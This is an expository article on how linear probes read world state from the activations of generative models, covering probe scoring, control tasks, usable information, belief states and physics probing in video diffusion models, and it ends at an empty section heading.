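# Evaluating linear probes as readouts of world state in generative models

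## Linear probes, world state, and the two places to check a reading

A linear probe is a linear function that predicts a chosen variable from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers fit the probe after the network is trained and leave the network unchanged. When the network is a generative model, one that produces text, game moves, images or video, the variable is often a fact about the world that the output depicts, such as the piece on a board square or the position of a ball. The output is a second source of evidence about that fact, and it may not match the probe's prediction. For example, a probe may recover the correct position of a ball from a video model whose next frame shows the ball somewhere else. In other cases, the frame shows the ball in the correct position but the probe's prediction is wrong.

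The world state is the set of true variables of an environment at a given moment. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes an environment with two equations. The state sₜ and an action aₜ determine the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and each state produces an observation, xₜ = g(sₜ). A model that learns from video receives only the observations. In a simulated environment, the researcher also has the states and can check both the probe and the model's output against them.

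### From activations to outputs

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes on a transformed list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A transformer, the design behind most current language models and many video models, first splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, game moves, patches of an image) and gives each token a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, a running sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Every layer takes its input from this sum through a linear projection and adds its result back. Since the layers themselves extract information linearly, a linear map is also a natural tool for someone studying the network.

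An autoregressive transformer produces one token at a time. A final linear map converts the last residual vector into a score for each possible next token, a sampling rule picks a token, and that token is added to the input for the next round. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, the network's prediction implies a guess at the finished sample, called the clean-sample estimate. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) points out that large video diffusion models denoise in the compressed space of an autoencoder. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the result into pixels. Anyone who probes a diffusion model has to choose a denoising step as well as a layer.

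Most video generators have no component that stores the world state explicitly. In their survey *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how such models advance a scene: they predict the next frame and append it to the history. Whatever the model has worked out about the ball must then lie in its latent state, meaning the activations from which it computes its next output. (The autoencoder's compressed code also goes by the name "latent", but it is a different thing.)

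### Fitting and scoring a probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. For a categorical variable, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the fitted parameters, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. For a numerical variable, the prediction is Wh + b.

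For example, Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed a model trained on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The model, IRIS, converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts what follows with a ten-layer transformer. Zhang ran 10,000 frames through the frozen model, saved the activations at every layer, and took the ball's true horizontal position from the console's memory. Zhang then fitted a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to predict the position from the activations, using four fifths of the frames for training and the remaining fifth for testing, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing once.

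Probes are usually scored by R² on the held-out data, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The probe on IRIS reached 0.85 at the model's best layer, so its squared error was 15% of the variance and its typical error was about 0.39 standard deviations. If the ball's position varied with a standard deviation of 15 pixels, the probe would typically miss by about six. The probe on DIAMOND, a diffusion model of the same game, scored 0.81 at the model's narrowest layer.

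For categories, the plain score is accuracy, which can be misleadingly high when one category is much more common than the others. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, correct for this by dividing the probe's error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common category, then subtracting the ratio from one. If a board square is empty 60% of the time, a probe with 90% accuracy gets a skill of 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75.

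### Three claims behind one score

Readers often take a good probe score to support three claims of different strength. The weakest is decodability, meaning that a linear map can recover the variable from the activations on new data better than a stated baseline. Held-out R² measures this directly.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the variable, so that its output depends on the information the probe decoded. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of probing in language research, Belinkov (2021) describes the gap between decodability and use as a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the probe's score measures a correlation between the activations and the variable. The experiments in the review have mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations along the gradient of a probe for subject–verb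 agreement, which improved the model's performance on examples that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed linearly decodable properties from the activations and found that properties with high probe scores did not necessarily cause a large loss of performance when removed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, so that it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict it.

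The third claim is editability through the probe, which means that when a researcher changes the activations until the probe outputs a new value, the model produces what a world with that value would produce. Showing that the model uses those activations does not guarantee editability. Pushing them along the probe's direction may disturb the next frame, which shows that they matter, without making the ball appear at the requested place. The probe's direction may also capture only part of the representation of the ball's position that the model relies on.

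### Probe space and observation space

A probe's reading belongs to probe space, the space of the variables that the probe reads. The model's output, which may be moves, tokens or frames, belongs to observation space. The reading and the output can each be right or wrong independently, which gives four cases. In the table, the ball's true column is 30.

| Case | Probe space | Observation space |
|---|---|---|
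| Both right | Reading: column 30 | Frame shows the ball in column 30 |
| Only the probe right | Reading: column 30 | Frame shows the ball in column 45 |
| Only the output right | Reading: column 45 | Frame shows the ball in column 30 |
| Both wrong | Reading: column 45 | Frame shows the ball in column 45, elsewhere, or not at all |

"Right" here means right within a tolerance, and both checks must refer to the same moment. After an edit, the requested state replaces the true one in these checks. Scores for edits need further care, as a later section explains.

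When the probe's reading and the generated frame both give the ball's correct position, the model may have computed that position and used it to generate the frame. It may also have generated the frame by another route, while the probe read a by-product of the model's processing. The position may be so plain in the latest input frame that almost any processing would preserve it. Or the probe may track something correlated with the ball's position, such as the position of a paddle that follows it.

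*Only the probe right* is the case that has attracted the most interest in video research. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) found speed, direction, momentum and gravity linearly decodable in three open-weight video diffusion models, and concluded that decodable state is not sufficient for physically consistent video. Later layers may discard or override the variable, or the probe may compute it from features that the model never combines. A model can also encode the current state correctly but predict the next one wrongly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed such a case for a simulated cart that balances a pole, encoding the state perfectly and adding noise to the predicted transitions. Probes kept an R² of 1 while control of the cart got worse. The same pattern can also come from an unlucky random sample, an autoencoder that blurs small objects, or a detector that fails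 to find the ball in the generated frame.

When a probe's reading is wrong but the model's output is correct, the model may encode the variable nonlinearly. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, Zhang's linear probe for the ball scored −0.27, while a small neural network fitted to the same activations scored 0.91. The probe may also have been fitted at the wrong layer, trained on too few examples, or applied to scenes unlike those in its training data. Another possibility is that the model produces the right frame without ever computing the variable. Brodjian and colleagues suggest this for a simple world of moving discs, where their model seems to shift the pattern of recent frames instead of computing where the discs are.

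If the reading and the frame are both wrong, the input may not have revealed the variable, or training may not have taught the model to extract it. The model may instead represent a definite but incorrect value, in which case the reading and the frame should err in the same direction by about the same amount. Comparing them directly with each other, as well as with the truth, helps identify this case.

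### Standard controls

Several of these explanations concern the probe or the data more than the model, and researchers have several ways to control for them, including how they split the data. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts close copies in both the training and test sets, and a probe can score well by memorizing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore keep episodes whole, fitting on 80% of 1,000 episodes and testing on the rest. Zhang reports five-fold cross-validation but doesn't say whether the folds keep episodes whole, so the 0.85 may be somewhat too high.

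Another check is to shuffle the labels by randomly reassigning the true values to frames, then refit the probe. If the refitted probe still predicts better than chance, that suggests a leak in the procedure. Its error also serves as a baseline. In the study by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, position probes had 0–7% of the shuffled control's error in most conditions, and velocity probes had 3–22%.

Shuffling destroys all structure, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that a flexible probe learned the task by itself from regularities in the input. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, the same wherever the word occurs. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task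 minus the accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the identity of a word is easier to read from the first.

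*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control-task design because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, which makes the control unlike language and best suited to a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which ranked it as the least selective, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. According to the paper, random labels do not ensure that success comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a code can transmit the labels, given the activations, so that the effort of extraction counts along with the final accuracy. Control tasks are also harder to apply to world state, because a continuously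 varying position has no obvious counterpart to a word type. Zhang's "selectivity gap" is a different quantity, defined as the R² of a nonlinear probe minus that of a linear one.

Probing a randomly initialised model shows how much of a score comes from the architecture alone. Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In the disc world of Brodjian and colleagues, nonlinear probes on an untrained network scored within 0.03 of those on the trained one in every variant except one, where discs vanish for several frames. Training made a clear difference in that variant, which requires the model to keep track of positions it can't see.

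Probes on the raw input show what was already easy to read before the model did anything. For the paddle in Breakout, the probe's R² is 0.9994 in IRIS and 0.9989 in the pixels, so the near-perfect score is no evidence about the model. For the ball, the scores are 0.85 in IRIS and −1.31 in the pixels. Overfitting probably explains part of that gap, since each frame has at least 4,096 pixel values and each fit used about 8,000 frames. A harder comparison is with the component that turns IRIS's frames into tokens, where the probe already scores 0.83 for the ball. The transformer that follows adds 0.02.

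No layer can contain more information about the ball than the whole input does, but a layer can make that information easier to extract, an idea that the theory of usable information makes precise. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore places every score between a floor, which simple features of the input already reach, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The informative number is (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor), the share of the available range that the probe recovers. In one test, small transformers estimated an effect from several noisy studies. A shift to noisier data cut the probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, but someone who saw only the raw score would have blamed the model.

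### Monitoring and steering

Developers and users keep discovering previously unknown capabilities and problematic behaviours in models, sometimes years after training, and Elhage and colleagues give this as the practical reason for looking inside them. A monitor built on a probe is most valuable when its reading is right and the model's output does not reveal the same information, but it has to beat a monitor that reads only the text. Garg rechecked published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chat model Llama-2-Chat. The probes score between 0.94 and 0.98, and a simple classifier on the words of the conversation scores between 0.92 and 0.98. The role-played conversations reveal these attributes by design, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the model represents them internally, and an operator could have learned about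 as much from the transcript.

Steering depends on editability, and a probe can mislead someone who uses it to check an edit. When Brodjian and colleagues tried to move a disc using a linear probe, they could make the probe's output match the requested position exactly, but the disc in the predicted frame did not move, so anyone who checked the edit only in probe space would have recorded a success.

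## What a gap between probe and output can mean in theory

A probe on a hidden layer may predict a ball's position better than a reading of the generated frame does. The model may have computed the position but not shown it in the frame, or the frame may contain the position in a form that is harder to read. We can seldom tell which from probe scores alone, because information theory limits how much information about the ball each stage of a computation can contain.

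### The data-processing inequality

Shannon's entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures the uncertainty about a variable Y in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty. By the data-processing inequality, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t, so computing on X cannot increase the information about Y. Anyone who has X can compute t(X), so t(X) contains no information about Y that X lacks.

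Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, applies the inequality to diffusion models that turn text into human movement. Let y be a property of the finished movement, x̂ the model's clean-sample estimate at some denoising step, a the activations of one layer, x the noisy input and u the text prompt. The model computes x̂ from a and x, and it computes a from x and u. Therefore

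I(y; x̂) ≤ I(y; a, x) ≤ I(y; x, u).

The middle term has to include everything the rest of the computation uses. Some diffusion models predict the noise and subtract it from the noisy input to get their estimate, so the noisy input reaches the output without passing through the probed layer. In a language model, attention lets later layers use the activations at earlier tokens. A probe usually takes one token's vector at one layer as input, so the output may well contain information that this vector lacks.

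The right-hand side of the chain limits any claim that a model has constructed information, whatever the model learned in training, because a layer with frozen weights is a fixed function of its inputs. Training can only make the ball's position easier to extract, and mutual information does not measure ease of extraction. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a code that maps every sentence to its own integer. The code has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of the language model BERT, which are far more useful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* had concluded from the inequality that probing is not meaningful, whereas *Conditional probing* concludes that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

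Probe scores do not establish that a model hides information. The left-hand side of the chain allows the output to contain strictly less information than the layer, and if it does, no readout of the output can recover the missing part. But a probe score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, since a better readout might extract more, and comparing two lower bounds does not reveal which of the true values is larger. Estimating mutual information directly is also notoriously hard for high-dimensional variables, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. One popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

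### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace Shannon's unlimited reader with a limited one. The reader has a set V of permitted prediction rules, called a predictive family. Each rule f takes an input x, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability distribution over the values of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any permitted rule achieves, and usable information is the reduction in surprise that comes from seeing X:

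H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must allow the reader to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. When V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For any smaller family, it depends on the reader as well as the data, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it observer-relative.

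The R² of a linear probe is a special case. Suppose each rule predicts a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a linear function of x and whose variance is fixed at ½. The surprise is then the squared error plus a constant. Without the input, the best average squared error is the variance of Y, and with the input it is the mean squared error of the best linear fit. The constant cancels in the difference, leaving R² times the variance of Y. Held-out R² therefore estimates the share of Y's variance that a linear function of x can predict.

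Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues consider encrypted messages and a reader with ordinary language-processing functions. The ciphertext and the plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but the reader can predict the topic far better from the plain text than from the ciphertext, where prediction is almost impossible. Decryption therefore increases usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality still holds for Shannon's mutual information.

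Growth is possible only when the processing step does something that the reader cannot. Suppose the reader applies a rule f to the processed data t(X). If the combined rule "first t, then f" also belongs to V, the reader could have applied it to X directly, without the processing. A linear function of a linear function is still linear, so a linear step can never raise the score of the best linear probe. If a network computes its output from the last layer by a linear map, the best linear probe on that layer therefore does at least as well as the best linear probe on the output. This holds for every variable, even if the network is untrained, so a higher score on the last layer is not a discovery about the model.

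### Conditional probing

A better question is what information the layer adds for someone who already has the output. Subtracting one probe's score from another's does not measure this. Hewitt and colleagues imagine activations that encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on these activations scores worse than a probe on word identity, and the difference is negative even though the activations contain exactly the information that word identity lacks.

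Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline B together with the activations φ(X), and the other receives B together with a vector of zeros:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

With negative cross-entropy as the performance measure, the difference estimates conditional usable information, I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)).

An earlier section left open why part of speech is easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo. With ordinary baseline subtraction, the first layer led by 0.04 bits (0.20 against 0.16) on coarse parts of speech. Conditioning on the word embeddings reduced the lead to 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20), so about half of the apparent advantage came from information the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information seemed to decay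 in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the part not available from the embeddings persists much deeper into the network.

To study hidden knowledge, Ghorbani uses the model's own clean-sample estimate as the baseline. For probes that predict a number with Gaussian errors, the conditional usable information is

½ log [(1 − R²_output) / (1 − R²_both)],

where R²_output is the best score from the output alone and R²_both the best score from output and layer together. The same gain in R² is worth more when the baseline is high. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 amounts to 0.144 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), and a rise from 0.30 to 0.35 to only 0.037. With unlimited data the gain cannot be negative, because the larger readout can always ignore the layer. If a measured gain comes out below zero, the larger readout was harder to fit on the available data.

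Hewitt and colleagues regard the family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the variable, to be chosen on grounds outside the theory. A small constructed example shows how much can depend on this choice.

### The exclusive-or example

Suppose a model's output shows two independent fair bits, a and b. A hidden layer holds a, b and their exclusive-or, c, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. A researcher wants to know whether the model has information about c that its output doesn't show.

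A linear regression on the layer reads c directly and reaches an R² of 1. Given only a or only b, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its covariance with each is zero. The best linear prediction from the output is therefore the constant ½, with an R² of 0. But c = a + b − 2ab, so a readout that can also use the product ab recovers c from the output without error.

| Readout | R² on the layer | R² on the output | Gain from adding the layer to the output |
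|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the stored values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, with the product ab allowed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The layer and the output each have one bit of mutual information with c, whichever readout the researcher picks. The gap in the first row comes from a limitation of the linear readout, and conditional probing does not remove it because the larger probe is also linear.

The layer does hold c in a more convenient form, which matters for a monitoring system that runs only linear readouts. But producing such a form doesn't require training. A single unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs ab on these inputs, and c is linearly decodable once ab is available. Wide untrained layers contain many units with similar nonlinearities, which is one reason to run the same probe on a randomly initialised network.

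Suppose instead that the output shows only a. Since c is independent of a, no readout of the output can predict c better than chance, although the layer still determines c exactly. In an experiment, a researcher can try to tell the cases apart by making the readout of the output more flexible. If the gap closes, the output contained the information. If the gap stays open, the output may lack the information, or the right readout may lie outside every family tried, as it would if the output encrypted the information.

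### What a perfect predictor has to keep

So far the variable has been whatever the researcher chose to probe. A separate body of theory, computational mechanics, starts from the model's task and asks how much of the past a predictor needs. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group histories by the futures that follow them. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state when

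P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the definition with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who has watched for long enough knows the position in the cycle, so there are three lasting causal states: the next symbol is 0, the next symbol is 1, or the next symbol is random. The value of the random bit doesn't affect what comes after it, so histories that differ only in that bit belong to the same causal state.

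Shalizi and Crutchfield proved their results for stationary processes with discrete symbols and discrete time steps. Given the causal state, the past and the future are independent, so a predictor that keeps only the causal state does as well as one that keeps the whole history. Any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well only splits causal states into smaller groups, apart from histories with zero probability. The causal states are the unique grouping that predicts this well with the least memory, which in the example is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

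A simulator may track more than the causal state. For example, it might count the moves in a game even though no rule depends on the count and no observation displays it. The history determines the count, but histories with different counts can have identical futures, so the causal state merges them. Brodjian and colleagues built a less obvious case from Othello, a board game in which players place tokens and flip the opponent's tokens they enclose. In one variant, they kept the placement rule but removed flipping. Every game then fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a token's cell determines its colour. Knowing which cells are full is enough to predict the legal moves, without representing colour separately. Linear probes for the board, including its colours, still scored a perfect 1.000, even on an untrained network.

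A probe can therefore succeed on a distinction that prediction does not require. In the Othello variant, it succeeds because each full cell always has the same colour in the data, so a probe that reads which cells are full also reads their colours. In the repeating process, the random bit is the latest token just after it appears, so its vector is still part of the residual stream and a linear probe on an early layer could recover it easily. The training objective does not require the model to erase information that prediction no longer needs, and Shalizi and Crutchfield's result allows a perfect predictor to keep extra distinctions.

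The causal state also depends on what the model may have to predict. When outside inputs such as camera movements affect the observations, two histories share a causal state only if they lead to the same predictions under every possible sequence of inputs. Allowing more inputs can therefore make the causal states finer. Brodjian and colleagues tested this idea by changing the viewpoint between frames.

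### Belief states in transformers

In Othello the moves determine the board. Many processes leave the true state uncertain, and the best a predictor can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state. Shai and colleagues call this distribution a belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from one hidden state to another, then the belief after seeing x is

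η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. The beliefs that keep recurring after a long history correspond to the causal states.

In the repeating process, suppose an observer starts with no idea of the position in the cycle. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer can be certain that a random bit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer should give equal probability to the next symbol being a fixed 0 and a fixed 1. The next symbol is 0 with probability ½ in both situations, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first and has only a ¼ chance of being 0 in the second. No readout, however flexible, could distinguish the two situations from the next-symbol probabilities, although the model will need the distinction one step later. The output at this step contains less Shannon information than an ideal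 predictor's memory, even though the model has made no mistake. A gap at a single step may therefore be information that the model needs for later outputs.

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained transformers represent belief states. They generated sequences from small processes whose hidden states they knew, computed the correct belief after every sequence, and fitted a linear probe to predict those beliefs from the residual stream. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. The probe found the same fractal in a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional final layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

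Brodjian and colleagues argue that the causal state can only be coarser than the simulator's state. This follows when the history fixes the simulator's state, as it does in Othello, but it fails in Mess3. The Mess3 generator has three states, but an optimal predictor must distinguish many more beliefs about them, so a probe that targets only the true hidden state would miss much of what prediction requires.

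The other process in the study emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. The probe failed on each single layer, including the final one, and succeeded only on the activations of all layers joined together. Distances between the represented beliefs tracked distances between the true beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (0.31). The model therefore represented distinctions that cannot be recovered from its next-symbol predictions.

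How far these results extend is uncertain. The processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For board games or natural language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store it only in compressed form. The theory also does not guarantee that the encoding is linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory does not determine where a transformer must store the beliefs, either. Unlike a recurrent network, which has to carry everything it will need in its latent state, a transformer can attend to earlier tokens and recompute a distinction when a prediction depends on it.

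### Whether later layers use what the probe reads

The information an ideal predictor needs does not determine how a particular network computes its output. The later layers might read the direction a probe found, or they might get the same information from elsewhere. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformers use the belief states to update predictions, and Ghorbani's comparison does not test whether a network uses the information a probe finds.

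In the exclusive-or example, more probing of the hidden layer would not show whether a network copies b to its output or computes it from a and c. Take two networks with the same hidden layer, containing a, b and c, where the exclusive-or of a and c always equals b. The copying network passes a and b to its output. The computing network passes on a but calculates its other output as the exclusive-or of a and c. The two networks have identical activations in this layer and identical outputs on every input, so any probe on the layer scores the same in both.

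Suppose a researcher flips c in the layer and leaves a and b unchanged. The linear probe's reading changes to the new value in both networks. The copying network's output does not change, so the edit succeeds only as measured by the probe. The computing network outputs a and 1 − b, whose exclusive-or is the new value of c.

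## Video models whose activations reveal physics that their videos break

Generated videos often look realistic while breaking basic physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, by Esmati, Nath and colleagues, is subtitled *When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show*. The subtitle has become shorthand for a popular claim that the correct physics is present in a model's activations but is lost by the time the model produces the frames. This claim combines an observation about activations with one about outputs, but the studies behind it mostly made the two observations on different videos.

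The method comes from work on still images. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) probed the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion while it generated images in 15 denoising steps. An invented scene has no true depth, so they ran existing depth and object detectors on each finished picture and trained linear probes to predict the detectors' outputs from the activations. By step 5, when the partly denoised picture still looks like noise, the probe's outline of the main object had a Dice overlap of 0.84 with the detector's outline in the finished picture (1 is a perfect match). Probes on a randomly initialised copy of the model reached at most 0.30, even at the last step.

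Chen and colleagues also edited the activations during the first five steps until the probe placed the object 90 to 120 pixels away, both horizontally and vertically. The median overlap between the requested outline and the object in the finished picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the edit. The layout therefore forms early and affects the image. But the labels came from the finished pictures, so the study could not have found activations that represent a scene correctly when the picture shows it incorrectly.

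### Speed and gravity in simulated videos

A physics simulator supplies labels that don't depend on the model's output. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues rendered 200 videos of each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding elastically, and a ball flying in an arc. They used these videos to probe the versions of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 that continue a given first frame.

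In this part of the study, Kneifl and colleagues used simulated videos rather than ones the models generated. They compressed each video with the model's autoencoder, added noise to the compressed code, and ran the network once on the result, together with the clean first frame and an empty prompt. The noise ranged from 10,000 times the power of the signal down to about a fortieth of it. A ridge regression predicted the simulator's value from the average activation of the tokens over the ball. A comparison probe used the network's input (the noised code and the first frame), averaged over the same tokens. Both probes used five-fold cross-validation that kept each video within one fold. Shuffled labels gave a mean R² of −0.056.

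The table shows R² at equal signal and noise power, averaged over ten layers. The comparison probe's scores, in parentheses, are calculated from the gaps that Kneifl and colleagues report.

| Variable | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Rolling direction, horizontal part | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
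| Strength of gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |

At this noise level, a linear probe could read most of the speed from the input, and Open-Sora's activations added nothing for the horizontal direction. The rows for gravity and launch angle are more interesting because the gap remains even at the lowest noise. The simulator drew a new value of gravity for every clip, between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², which is about 2% of gravity on Earth. A probe that predicts this value measures how sharply a slow path curves, and its success doesn't show that the model has learned how fast things fall in everyday life.

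At the heaviest noise, the comparison probe scored at chance while the activations already revealed the ball's speed and direction. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the networks construct this information during denoising. But by the data-processing inequality, the network can only have got the ball's direction from its input. The prompt was empty and a still first frame doesn't show direction, so it must have come from the noised code. For Wan, that code covers more than 130,000 positions in space and time. The network's attention may have pooled a faint trace of the ball's path from many of these positions, which a linear probe on an average cannot do.

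### How the choice of tokens can help the probe

The direction may also come from the researchers' choice of tokens. They averaged over the tokens in a disc centred on the ball's true position in every frame, which they took from the simulator. The disc covers only 1–2% of the tokens. When the probe averaged over all tokens instead, its R² for gravity fell from 0.92 to 0.13 in Wan, from 0.90 to 0.23 in CogVideoX and from 0.61 to 0.17 in Open-Sora. Kneifl and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks compute physical quantities from the whole clip and store them at the object.

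But if an activation also encodes its token's position in the frame, a disc that follows the ball reveals part of the ball's path. The comparison probe used the same disc, but the raw code may contain much less information about position, so the comparison doesn't fully control for this. Kneifl and colleagues also tested a decoy disc that moved along a mirror image of the path, away from the ball. They acknowledge that the tracking may leak information, since the probe could still predict directions to some extent from the decoy, but it did substantially better with the disc on the ball.

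A probe that reads a single time slice of the video is less affected by the leak, because one position gives little information about how a path curves. The R² for gravity was between 0.41 and 0.81 from one slice of activations, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the same slice of the clean code. The networks had evidently combined information from several frames and put the result in the activations at the ball's position, in a form the probe could read.

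Probes could also read the balls' speed after a collision from time slices before it, with 80% of the normal score in Wan and just over half in the other two models. Kneifl and colleagues call this anticipation, but it isn't a forecast, because attention covers the entire clip and the network had received a noised copy of what happened after the collision.

They also applied the probes to new scenes, with a different floor, a soda can instead of a ball, a different camera angle, or five balls instead of two. The unchanged probes had a negative R² in 26 of 57 tests, although the median correlation between prediction and truth was 0.896. The predictions were mostly in the right order but on the wrong scale. After they fitted a new scale and offset on ten videos from the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora, whose probes had scored 0.84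 in their original scene. Anyone who uses such a probe as a monitor would have to recalibrate it for each kind of scene, and for some models that wouldn't be enough.

### Position without velocity in cluttered scenes

*RIGIDBENCH* (Jain and Wu, 2026) probed a newer model, Wan 2.2, on harder videos, in which everyday objects fall, bounce, roll down ramps and hit each other in photorealistic rooms and outdoor scenes. Jain and Wu added noise to 5,000 simulated videos and fitted a separate probe at each of 30 layers and five noise levels. Each probe predicted the state of one object in one short time slot from the average of the tokens the object covered.

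A linear probe predicted position with an R² of 0.709, averaged over layers and noise levels. The R² was −0.006 with shuffled labels and 0.388 with the same architecture and random weights, so more than half of the score was available without training the video model. The gap between the trained and random models was much smaller when the probe was a small neural network, with an R² of 0.878 for the trained model and 0.769 for the random one.

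The position score of 0.709 may also partly reflect which scene the video shows. The probe predicts the object's location in the coordinates of the simulated world, and the same eight scenes appear in the training and test videos. A probe that can identify the room could predict roughly where its table is, and so where an object on the table is. A baseline that predicts each scene's average position would show how much of the score this explains.

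The linear probes recovered almost no information about motion or rotation. Their mean R² was 0.024 for orientation, −0.095 for angular velocity and −14.958 for velocity, where even the best of 150 probes scored −1.497. A score so far below zero means that the fit itself failed, so we should not use it to judge how well Wan represents velocity. The neural-network probes are more informative, with a mean of −0.010 and a best score of 0.278.

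Kneifl and colleagues could decode speed almost perfectly from an earlier version of Wan, but their task was much easier than Jain and Wu's. Their ball rolled at a constant speed, and they averaged over the clip before fitting the probe. Jain and Wu probed for velocity in each time slot, in scenes where objects change speed abruptly on impact. Their target was also a direction in world coordinates, while the camera angle varied between clips, so the same movement across the screen could correspond to different velocities. The two results are compatible, and neither settles whether Wan represents velocity in general.

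### Impossible events in inverted videos

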